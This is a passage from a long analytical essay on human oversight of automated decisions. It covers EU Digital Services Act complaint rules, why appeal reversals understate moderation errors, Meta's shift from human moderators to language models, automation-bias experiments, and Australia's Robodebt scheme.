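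If each default costs $3,000, the experiment would cost $300,000 before counting the interest that the other 900 borrowers pay. A large lender could afford this and might profit from what it learned. But neither Regulation B nor the new banking guidance requires the experiment, and applicants who believe the software wrongly refuses people like them can't run it themselves.

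## Content moderation with human review only on complaint

A social media platform can look again at a post it removed, whereas a lender can't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid. This makes mistakes in content moderation fairly easy to measure. Platforms still leave much of the search for mistakes to their users, because the law generally lets software remove a post and requires human review only if somebody complains.

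Content moderation means deciding which posts, adverts and accounts break the law or the platform's own rules. A platform can remove a post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. No federal law in the US requires a person to take part in any of these decisions. The EU also lets software decide alone, but its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose what the software does and to put staff in charge of complaints. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024.

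### Disclosure instead of prior approval

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a platform that restricts a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to explain which law or rule the post broke, whether software found the post, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. Every platform except the smaller ones must also send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

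Article 15 requires regular reports on moderation, including indicators of the software's accuracy and its "possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break down the accuracy indicators by language. But the Act doesn't define the error rate or set a maximum. One platform could recheck a random sample of its decisions while another counted successful appeals, and the two methods can produce very different error rates.

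Each year, these very large platforms must also assess the risks their services pose, including risks to freedom of expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must pay for an independent audit as well. Amazon challenged its place in this group, arguing that online shops don't pose such risks and that the extra duties were disproportionate. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the court disagreed because it saw a systemic risk of illegal content in online marketplaces.

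The risk assessment is the closest the Act comes to prior approval. A platform must assess the risks before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on them. This could include software that replaces thousands of moderators. But the platform decides whether the impact is critical, writes the assessment itself and can launch without the Commission's agreement. The Act does not require it to show that the software makes as few mistakes as the moderators did.

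### Who reads the complaint

Users have at least six months to complain about a decision, free of charge. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make them "solely on the basis of automated means". As in Article 22 of the GDPR, the word "solely" could allow a platform to comply with only a nominal human check. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and the median time they take to answer, but not how long a person spent reading each complaint.

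The user also carries much of the burden of proof. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains "sufficient grounds" to conclude that the post was neither illegal nor against the rules. Suppose a platform suspends a shop for selling fake handbags, and the owner's invoices leave it unclear whether the bags are real. The suspension can stand, even though no person took part in the original decision.

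In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) explains that users couldn't say why they were appealing or attach evidence. They still had to persuade Meta, which owns both platforms, to change its decision.

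Meta has promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that these commitments were legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out.

The commitments make it easier to submit evidence, but they don't settle who will examine it. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta may be automating its handling of complaints as well as its original decisions. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 cases across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will check the files and what role automation will play. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting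 content. The Commission had no other open case on Meta's moderation or complaints process.

The Meta case therefore ended without testing whether Article 20(6) provides an effective check. Other enforcement has mostly concerned design and transparency. A German court ordered TikTok to change the reporting mechanism on its website (Brandstätter, 2026, *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules*). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) concerned transparency and researchers' access to data, which could at least help outsiders study moderation.

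The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, dated 3 December 2026, concerns harmful content that a platform fails to remove. It focuses on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk of scam adverts, which had produced billions of impressions in the EU. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta therefore has a reason to remove more adverts, and if it removes too many, users will want a good complaints process.

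A user who loses a complaint can also go to a certified dispute settlement body. As Courthouse News explains, platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

### Thirty percent of complaints succeed

Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms in the public database and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of these decisions automatically.

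But the platforms write these entries themselves, and an earlier audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found many inconsistencies in them. The entries also don't include the posts, so researchers can count the automated decisions but can't check whether they were right.

Complaints provide some evidence about that. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, so about 30% of their challenges succeeded. The dispute settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases.

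Fifty million reversals show that complaining is worthwhile for many people. Users who know they broke the rules are probably less likely to complain, so the 30% reversal rate can't be taken as the error rate for all of the platforms' decisions. The total combines mistakes by software with mistakes by people, so it doesn't show which decides better.

### Why reversals understate mistakes

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 100,000 of those removals are mistakes. Users appeal 5% of the mistaken removals and win every appeal, so the platform reverses 5,000 decisions, or 0.5% of its removals. If it reports that figure as its error rate, it counts the other 95,000 mistakes as correct decisions and understates the true rate of 10% by a factor of 20.

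Different combinations of mistakes and appeals can also produce the same number of reversals:

| Wrong removals per 1,000,000 | Wrongly affected users who appeal | Reversals | Apparent error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

An outsider who sees only the reversals can't distinguish the first platform from the second, even though the second makes a tenth as many mistakes. The third platform is the same as the first except that its appeals form is worse, so four-fifths of the people who would have appealed give up. This makes it appear five times as accurate as the first. A regulator that rewarded low reversal rates would therefore encourage platforms to make appeals difficult.

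The share of appeals that succeed isn't a reliable substitute. If 1% of the 900,000 users whose posts broke the rules also appeal, and all lose, the first platform receives 14,000 appeals and upholds 36% of them. If 5% of those users appeal, the success rate falls to 10%. This matches the true error rate only because both groups are now equally likely to appeal.

A random audit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains. The platform, or preferably someone else, picks 1,000 of the million removals at random and has qualified people judge them again. They should find about 100 mistakes, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 8% to 12%. With 10,000 removals, the interval narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%. The auditors shouldn't see the software's decision first, since automation bias could lead them to agree with it.

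Auditors also need to be accurate. If 10% of removals are mistakes, auditors who wrongly object to 5% of the correct removals and miss 5% of the mistakes will report an error rate of 14%. They can reduce this problem by having several people judge each post independently and then discuss the posts they disagree on.

To find harmful content the software missed, a platform needs a separate sample of posts that stayed up. This sample has to be much larger than a sample of removed posts, because most posts are harmless. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 1,000 will contain one violation on average. A platform can still afford to review a larger sample, especially if it concentrates on posts that many people see.

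### YouTube in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that the pandemic would leave it with fewer reviewers in its offices. Its software, which normally flagged videos for people to assess, would now remove more of them without human review. YouTube warned that some of the removed videos would not have broken its rules.

YouTube's enforcement reports give the figures for the first two quarters of that year:

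| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last row is better evidence of a change in YouTube's error rate, though it can't establish the rate in either quarter. If wrongly affected users were as likely to appeal and win in the second quarter as in the first, the true error rate roughly doubled. It would have risen from about 7% to 14% if 10% of them successfully appealed in each quarter, or from about 13% to 28% if 5% did.

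Users may have changed how often they appealed, though. A strike is a penalty that can eventually lead to a user losing their channel, and YouTube generally didn't issue strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. This gave users less reason to appeal, so the figures might understate the increase in mistakes. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have helped more of them succeed. The first quarter also already included two weeks of reduced review.

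The experiment also tested the software at only one setting. With fewer reviewers, YouTube had to either leave up more harmful videos or remove more harmless ones. It chose to remove more harmless ones, accepting lower accuracy on subjects such as violent extremism and child safety. A setting more cautious about removal would have wrongly removed fewer videos but missed more dangerous ones. By September YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers.

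Facebook had the opposite problem with posts about suicide and self-injury, which it relied heavily on people to assess. It acted on about 1.7 million such posts in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second. It also had too few reviewers to offer an appeal for every decision, so appeals fell sharply across the platform. A regulator that measured accuracy by counting reversals on appeal would have seen an improvement just as Facebook lost much of its ability to correct mistakes.

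The software of 2020 was much weaker than today's, so these results are weak evidence of how often a current model is wrong. They are still a useful warning about relying on appeals, because an emergency can cause more mistakes and at the same time remove the people who correct them.

### Meta's own test for replacing reviewers

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced a much larger and more deliberate change. Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside contractors, once the systems "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture among the companies that had supplied moderators. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that Meta didn't say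 how much of its contract workforce it might cut.

Meta has in effect adopted a human-required default that no law imposed, and has given itself the burden of proof. Its standard sounds demanding. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new technology must do consistently better in all of the company's tests before it takes over. Meta compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and requires each model to meet "specific accuracy benchmarks".

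Meta chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results. It hasn't published the benchmarks and can change them without asking anyone. IDx-DR's maker had to report how many patients its software got wrong, but Meta can announce that a model passed without revealing how close it came to failing.

"Current methods" is also a weak baseline because it can change during the rollout. If experienced contractors leave when they hear that their contracts are ending, the remaining reviewers may make more mistakes, which would make them easier for software to outperform. Once software has replaced the reviewers, it becomes the current method, so the next model only has to outperform the previous one, and Meta may have no recent human results to compare it with.

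### The test results and who reported them

Meta's announcement included early results for three systems. One stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another helped cut user reports of impersonation by more than 80% for the most frequently impersonated celebrities. The third found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did and lowered the error rate by more than 60%.

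The third result is the most relevant to replacing people because it covers both missed violations and mistakes. Software that catches new scams is a valuable addition to a review team, but the team may catch scams that the software misses. Even for the third result, Meta didn't say how many decisions it tested or what the original mistake rate was. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%.

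Later averages were much more modest. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations in Meta's internal tests. Meta supplied these averages, so they aren't independent evidence either. Given the lower figures, Meta seems to have picked some of its most impressive results for the March announcement.

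An average can also hide groups for which the software is worse than human reviewers. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of decisions in every language. The software lowers this to 8.4% in the languages that account for nine-tenths of decisions but raises it to 11.4% in the rest. The overall error rate falls to 8.7%, a 13% reduction, but people who use the less common languages face 14% more errors.

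Meta could easily test for this. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time and software is wrong 8.7% of the time, a test of 10,000 decisions by each gives a 95% interval for the improvement of about 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. These mistakes are common enough to measure, unlike the rare failures of flight software. A platform that makes millions of moderation decisions can therefore repeat the test for each major language and type of violation, and has little excuse for offering only a global average.

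According to heise online, the Financial Times's informants also said that language models had replaced half of all human review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025, but 2026 seems more likely because Meta said in December 2025 that it was still testing the models.

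Some Meta employees doubted that it had met its standard. They told the newspaper that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, and that the rollout was too fast for the amount of oversight. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that it was replacing reviewers to help pay for its AI investments, although the change could reportedly save it billions of dollars a year. An anonymous complaint doesn't prove that the software is worse than people, but Meta could answer it by publishing the tests.

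Meta also changed models during the rollout, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Results for one model don't necessarily apply to the other. Meta's rules require each new model to pass the tests, but outsiders can't tell which model produced the 13% figure.

### One removal in ten

Meta publishes one measure that doesn't rely on appeals: enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced the measure and reported it as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so Meta acknowledged that about one removal in ten was a mistake. This is close to the true error rate in the example of the million removals.

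According to the same report, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both statements can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Counting mistakes against all posts makes them look rare, but for someone whose post was removed, the relevant figure is one in ten. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items a quarter. If the total were 200 billion, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 200 million wrong removals.

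By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also credited language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. These results are reasonably good for the new systems, which had reportedly taken over half of the human reviews without an obvious loss of precision. However, the averages don't separate decisions by software from decisions by people, and Meta was also changing other parts of its enforcement.

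Precision also doesn't count the violations Meta leaves up. A platform could reach 99% precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta therefore estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to prohibited content, by labelling samples. In 2025 it changed how it trained its reviewers, and the measured prevalence of several kinds of prohibited content rose, largely because the reviewers labelled the samples differently.

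Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI will now help measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable, but if the measuring system makes the same mistakes with slang as the moderation system, it will count the harmful posts that moderation missed as acceptable. People should therefore continue to label at least part of the sample. The report also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025. A brief increase like that can barely show in a quarterly average.

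### The Oversight Board asks for the tests

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. Its co-chairs responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the possibility of fewer wrong removals, better explanations and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results and allow independent oversight.

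On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research on how companies should use language models in moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the work will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. This gives someone outside the company a chance to examine the software, though the public still can't see the evidence. The Board is also asking how to test and audit such systems. Meta has reportedly given them half of the reviews that humans used to do, and even a highly critical report wouldn't oblige it to bring the reviewers back.

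### Delay and trauma as costs of human review

The case for letting software act first is strongest where waiting does harm. A scam advert that gets 2,000 views an hour will be seen about 33 times if software removes it within a minute, but 24,000 times if it stays up for 12 hours awaiting human review. Every additional view of a video of an attack or a child's abuse can do harm, and people can copy the video while it is still up.

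Human review also harms the reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people. Aswad and colleagues say one benefit of Meta's change is that reviewers see less disturbing material. A fair comparison of software with people should include these injuries as well as error rates.

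In some languages, keeping human reviewers wouldn't preserve a check. Meta says its earlier systems covered about 80 languages and that the new ones cover the languages of 98% of people online. Where nobody competent was reviewing posts, even mediocre software may be an improvement. Meta would still have to show that it works in those languages, because software that can process a language may still misclassify its insults and jokes.

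These arguments apply much less to a political joke or a small business's account. Reading a joke is unlikely to traumatise a reviewer, and leaving it up for another hour usually does little damage. When a business is suspended, the delay comes after the automated decision, and the owner loses sales while waiting for someone to read the appeal. Meta has promised that people will keep making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but the owner still has to appeal to reach a person.

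Regular audits would need far fewer reviewers than checking every removal. If a platform's software removes a million posts, rechecking a random 1%, or 10,000 posts, would take only 30,000 judgments even if three people judged each one.

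## What goes unchecked under each default

A platform that rechecks a random sample of its removals can find mistakes that nobody complained about. Without an audit, those mistakes are part of an oversight gap, a class of errors that no person, test or procedure can catch. Both defaults leave such gaps. Reviewers may approve nearly everything under a human-required default, and an automation-permitted default may leave nobody in the process to notice errors.

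### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 0.5% of the 9,800 correct decisions. This fixes 60 errors and adds 49, leaving 189. A reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors fixes 20 and adds the same 49, leaving 229, which is more than the 200 errors without a reviewer.

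| Share of errors caught | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 49 | 229 |
| 24.5% | 49 | 49 | 200 |
| 30% | 60 | 49 | 189 |
| 80% | 160 | 49 | 89 |

If the software's error rate is e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly reverses a share r of the correct decisions, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

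c × e > r × (1 − e)

This condition becomes harder to meet as the software improves. If the software makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 200, the reviewer has to catch more than 99.5% of them for the review to help overall. If it makes 40, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good. A human check can therefore help when a regulator first requires it and do harm five years later, even if the reviewer works the same way as before.

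The organisation may not notice that a reviewer is performing poorly, because it usually sees only how often the reviewer reverses a decision. The reviewer who catches 10% of errors makes 69 reversals, which looks like attentiveness, but 49 of them overturn correct decisions. Planting known errors among the cases, as a developer of medical software could, would reveal the problem.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If each of the software's errors does five times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the reviewer who catches 10% prevents 100 units of harm and causes 49. Such a reviewer could be a doctor who sends some healthy patients for an unnecessary scan but occasionally finds a tumour that the software missed.

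### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Those catch rates are invented, but experiments have found rates about as low. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers prepared suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

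| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 25 correctly. A hospital that accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 correctly. The very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions, so even their review added little accuracy.

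Real reviewers may do better or worse than the radiologists in the study. The study's software was wrong 30% of the time, too often for any company to sell it, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The study also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Still, automation bias clearly affected even the experts.

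Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readings, this is only weak evidence that experts resist false alarms.

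People who receive wrong advice can also do worse than people who receive none, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice improved their results tenfold (presumably in the odds of a right answer), so the same tool could be very helpful or harmful depending on how often it was right.

Explaining the advice doesn't reliably solve the problem. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easy-to-follow explanation. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These results weaken the case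 for the FDA's exclusion of advisory software, which depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation.

Reviewers may also have their own reasons to let an error through. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

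*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In the trial it reports, physicians saw real patients, and some of the physicians had help from a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who hadn't, which the researchers considered compelling evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted its assessments. This is reassuring about copying, but similar notes don't show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment, and a reviewer's catch rate depends on that response.

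### When people and AI do worse together

People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved so much since that the size of this gap is out of date, but the physicians clearly missed most of the available benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that training people to use AI helps.

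*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

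This is to be expected, because when the software is good, a reviewer has fewer errors to find but just as many chances to overturn a correct decision. But Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go too far when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose people are right 85% of the time, and a new model raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95%. The accuracy of the two together might rise from 88% to 92%. Outcomes would then have improved, even though the combination went from being more accurate than the AI alone to being less accurate.

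The meta-analysis also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. A hospital that compares its doctors before and after they get the software may therefore see an improvement. A company that wants to remove the doctors can compare doctors using the software with the software alone, and cite the same experiments as evidence that the doctors make the results worse. Most such experiments also measure average accuracy over a short period, so they provide little evidence about a reviewer whose main value is in stopping a rare disaster.

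### Jobs that nobody could do well

Crootof and colleagues blame much of the failure of human review on how lawmakers design the job. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People handle context and exceptions well, and machines are fast and consistent, so lawmakers add a person to the machine and expect all of these strengths. But the combination can be slow, because every case waits for the person, and inconsistent, because the person's biases affect the outcome. If the machine sets the pace instead, the person has no time to consider context.

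The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how hard it can be to separate human error from bad design. The staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core. But their instruments showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Replacing the staff with more careful people would not have fixed either instrument problem.

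Crootof and colleagues also point out that people in the loop do more than correct errors. A person might be there to give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down, take responsibility, or keep a job. A benefits officer who explains refusals properly may be worth paying even if they never change one, and the count of 189 or 229 errors doesn't measure that value. Explaining decisions requires time with claimants, while catching errors requires information the software didn't have. A law that only requires "human involvement" doesn't specify which the employer must provide.

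Taking responsibility is the role most open to abuse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS quotes Elish's view that jumping into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well".

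The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. The self-driving car had been in autonomous mode for almost 20 minutes and alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian, according to The Parliament Magazine. The driver had been watching a television show on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But US accident investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Boeing initially blamed the pilots after the crashes involving MCAS, its automated flight-control software. If a company expects the operator to take the blame, it has less reason to find out beforehand whether anyone could do the operator's job.

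The EDPS lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it considers false or too optimistic:

- About the technology: the system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: automation doesn't influence human judgment, a supervised decision isn't automated, supervisors have real authority, people and machines work better in combination, supervisors have a practical way to override the system, explanations improve oversight, and oversight can make up for a poor system.
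- About the supervisors: they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they intend to do it.

Several of these failed at once in Poland's employment offices, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. On paper, the system would still have satisfied a rule that a person must be able to change the decision.

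An inspector can look for many of these faults, such as a missing override button or an impossible workload. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes randomised trials of the oversight, before a high-risk system goes into use, to find out whether supervisors catch errors. Such trials could also measure the errors that reviewers add.

### When nobody is left to compare

Removing the reviewer avoids badly designed jobs and wrong reversals, but it may leave the organisation with no recent human decisions to compare with the software's. Meta also faces this risk. Without that comparison, a gradual decline in the software's decisions can look like normal operation.

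Suppose an agency replaces staff with software that has a 2% error rate, and the rate later rises to 3% because people's working patterns change. If experienced staff decide 2,000 random cases from scratch each year, the agency will find about 40 errors in the first year and about 60 in a year when the rate is 3%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from just above zero to about two percentage points, so the sample is barely large enough to detect the change, but without it the agency would have to wait for complaints.

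Software also repeats a mistake in every case where it applies the faulty rule. If 100 officers each handle 1,000 cases and one of them misunderstands how to count self-employed income, the mistake can affect at most 1,000 cases, and a colleague may notice that officer's odd results. If the same error is in the software, it can affect all 100,000 cases, and no group of results stands out because the same rule produced them all.

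Once someone finds a uniform error, the agency can correct the rule in one place and search its records for everyone affected, whereas an officer's lapses when tired are almost impossible to trace. Early detection is therefore unusually valuable, but under an automation-permitted default it often depends on the people who receive the decisions. They see only their own cases, and a complaints system reveals only the mistakes that people contest, as the figures on content moderation appeals illustrate.

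### Losing the skill to take over

If the software fails, a person has to resume the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this may go badly. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator then gets less practice and has to take over when something unusual has happened.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent may ask for permission to continue so often that its user stops reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Programmers who supervise coding agents may also become less familiar with the code they are supposed to check. Some of this evidence comes from users' own reports, which help identify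 the problem but are weaker evidence of how common it is.

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for precancerous growths called adenomas in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

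Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had and hadn't used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have been more rushed in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was no better than their rate without AI in the first period and suggests that something besides lost skill may have changed. The study covered only 19 experienced doctors, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill developed over more than 2,000 procedures each.

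Skill loss is a risk under both defaults. Reviewers who keep their jobs but rely on the software lose some skill, and people who stop doing the work altogether lose more. This can also make an automation-permitted default hard to undo. If a critic eventually proves that the software does unacceptable harm, there may no longer be enough trained people to replace it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed a human check from welfare debt collection and left people to disprove the debts they were accused of owing. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

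Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based their benefits on what they had actually earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the income figures employers gave the tax office. Before Robodebt, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay records.

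Under Robodebt, the department instead asked the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year, and used these averages to calculate a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and spent the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, this produces an apparent overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the person owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435.

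Recipients now lost if the evidence was missing, and it often was. The letters could ask about income from five years earlier, although the department's website had said to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department left out the compliance division's phone number to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would arise because people didn't respond. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging.

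The department had tried the online system on about 1,000 recipients, in pilots that nobody properly evaluated, before it began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. It was then challenging as many people in a week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Before Robodebt, recipients were protected by an officer who had to find out what they had earned. Merely having an officer apply the average would have produced the same false debts. In one 2015 version of the scheme, staff did the work by hand but still relied on the tax office's figures when recipients didn't respond. The EDPS and the Royal Commission describe the staff's role differently, but on either account nobody was checking the income. The EDPS says staff formally reviewed the notices but approved them to meet targets, while the Royal Commission found that the department wanted most cases to proceed online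 with little or no staff involvement.

### How Robodebt survived its critics

By January 2017, newspapers had reported many obviously wrong debts, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. It didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a decision that applied more widely. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

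When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. An individual could therefore meet the burden of proof and win without changing the outcome for the next person with the same kind of debt.

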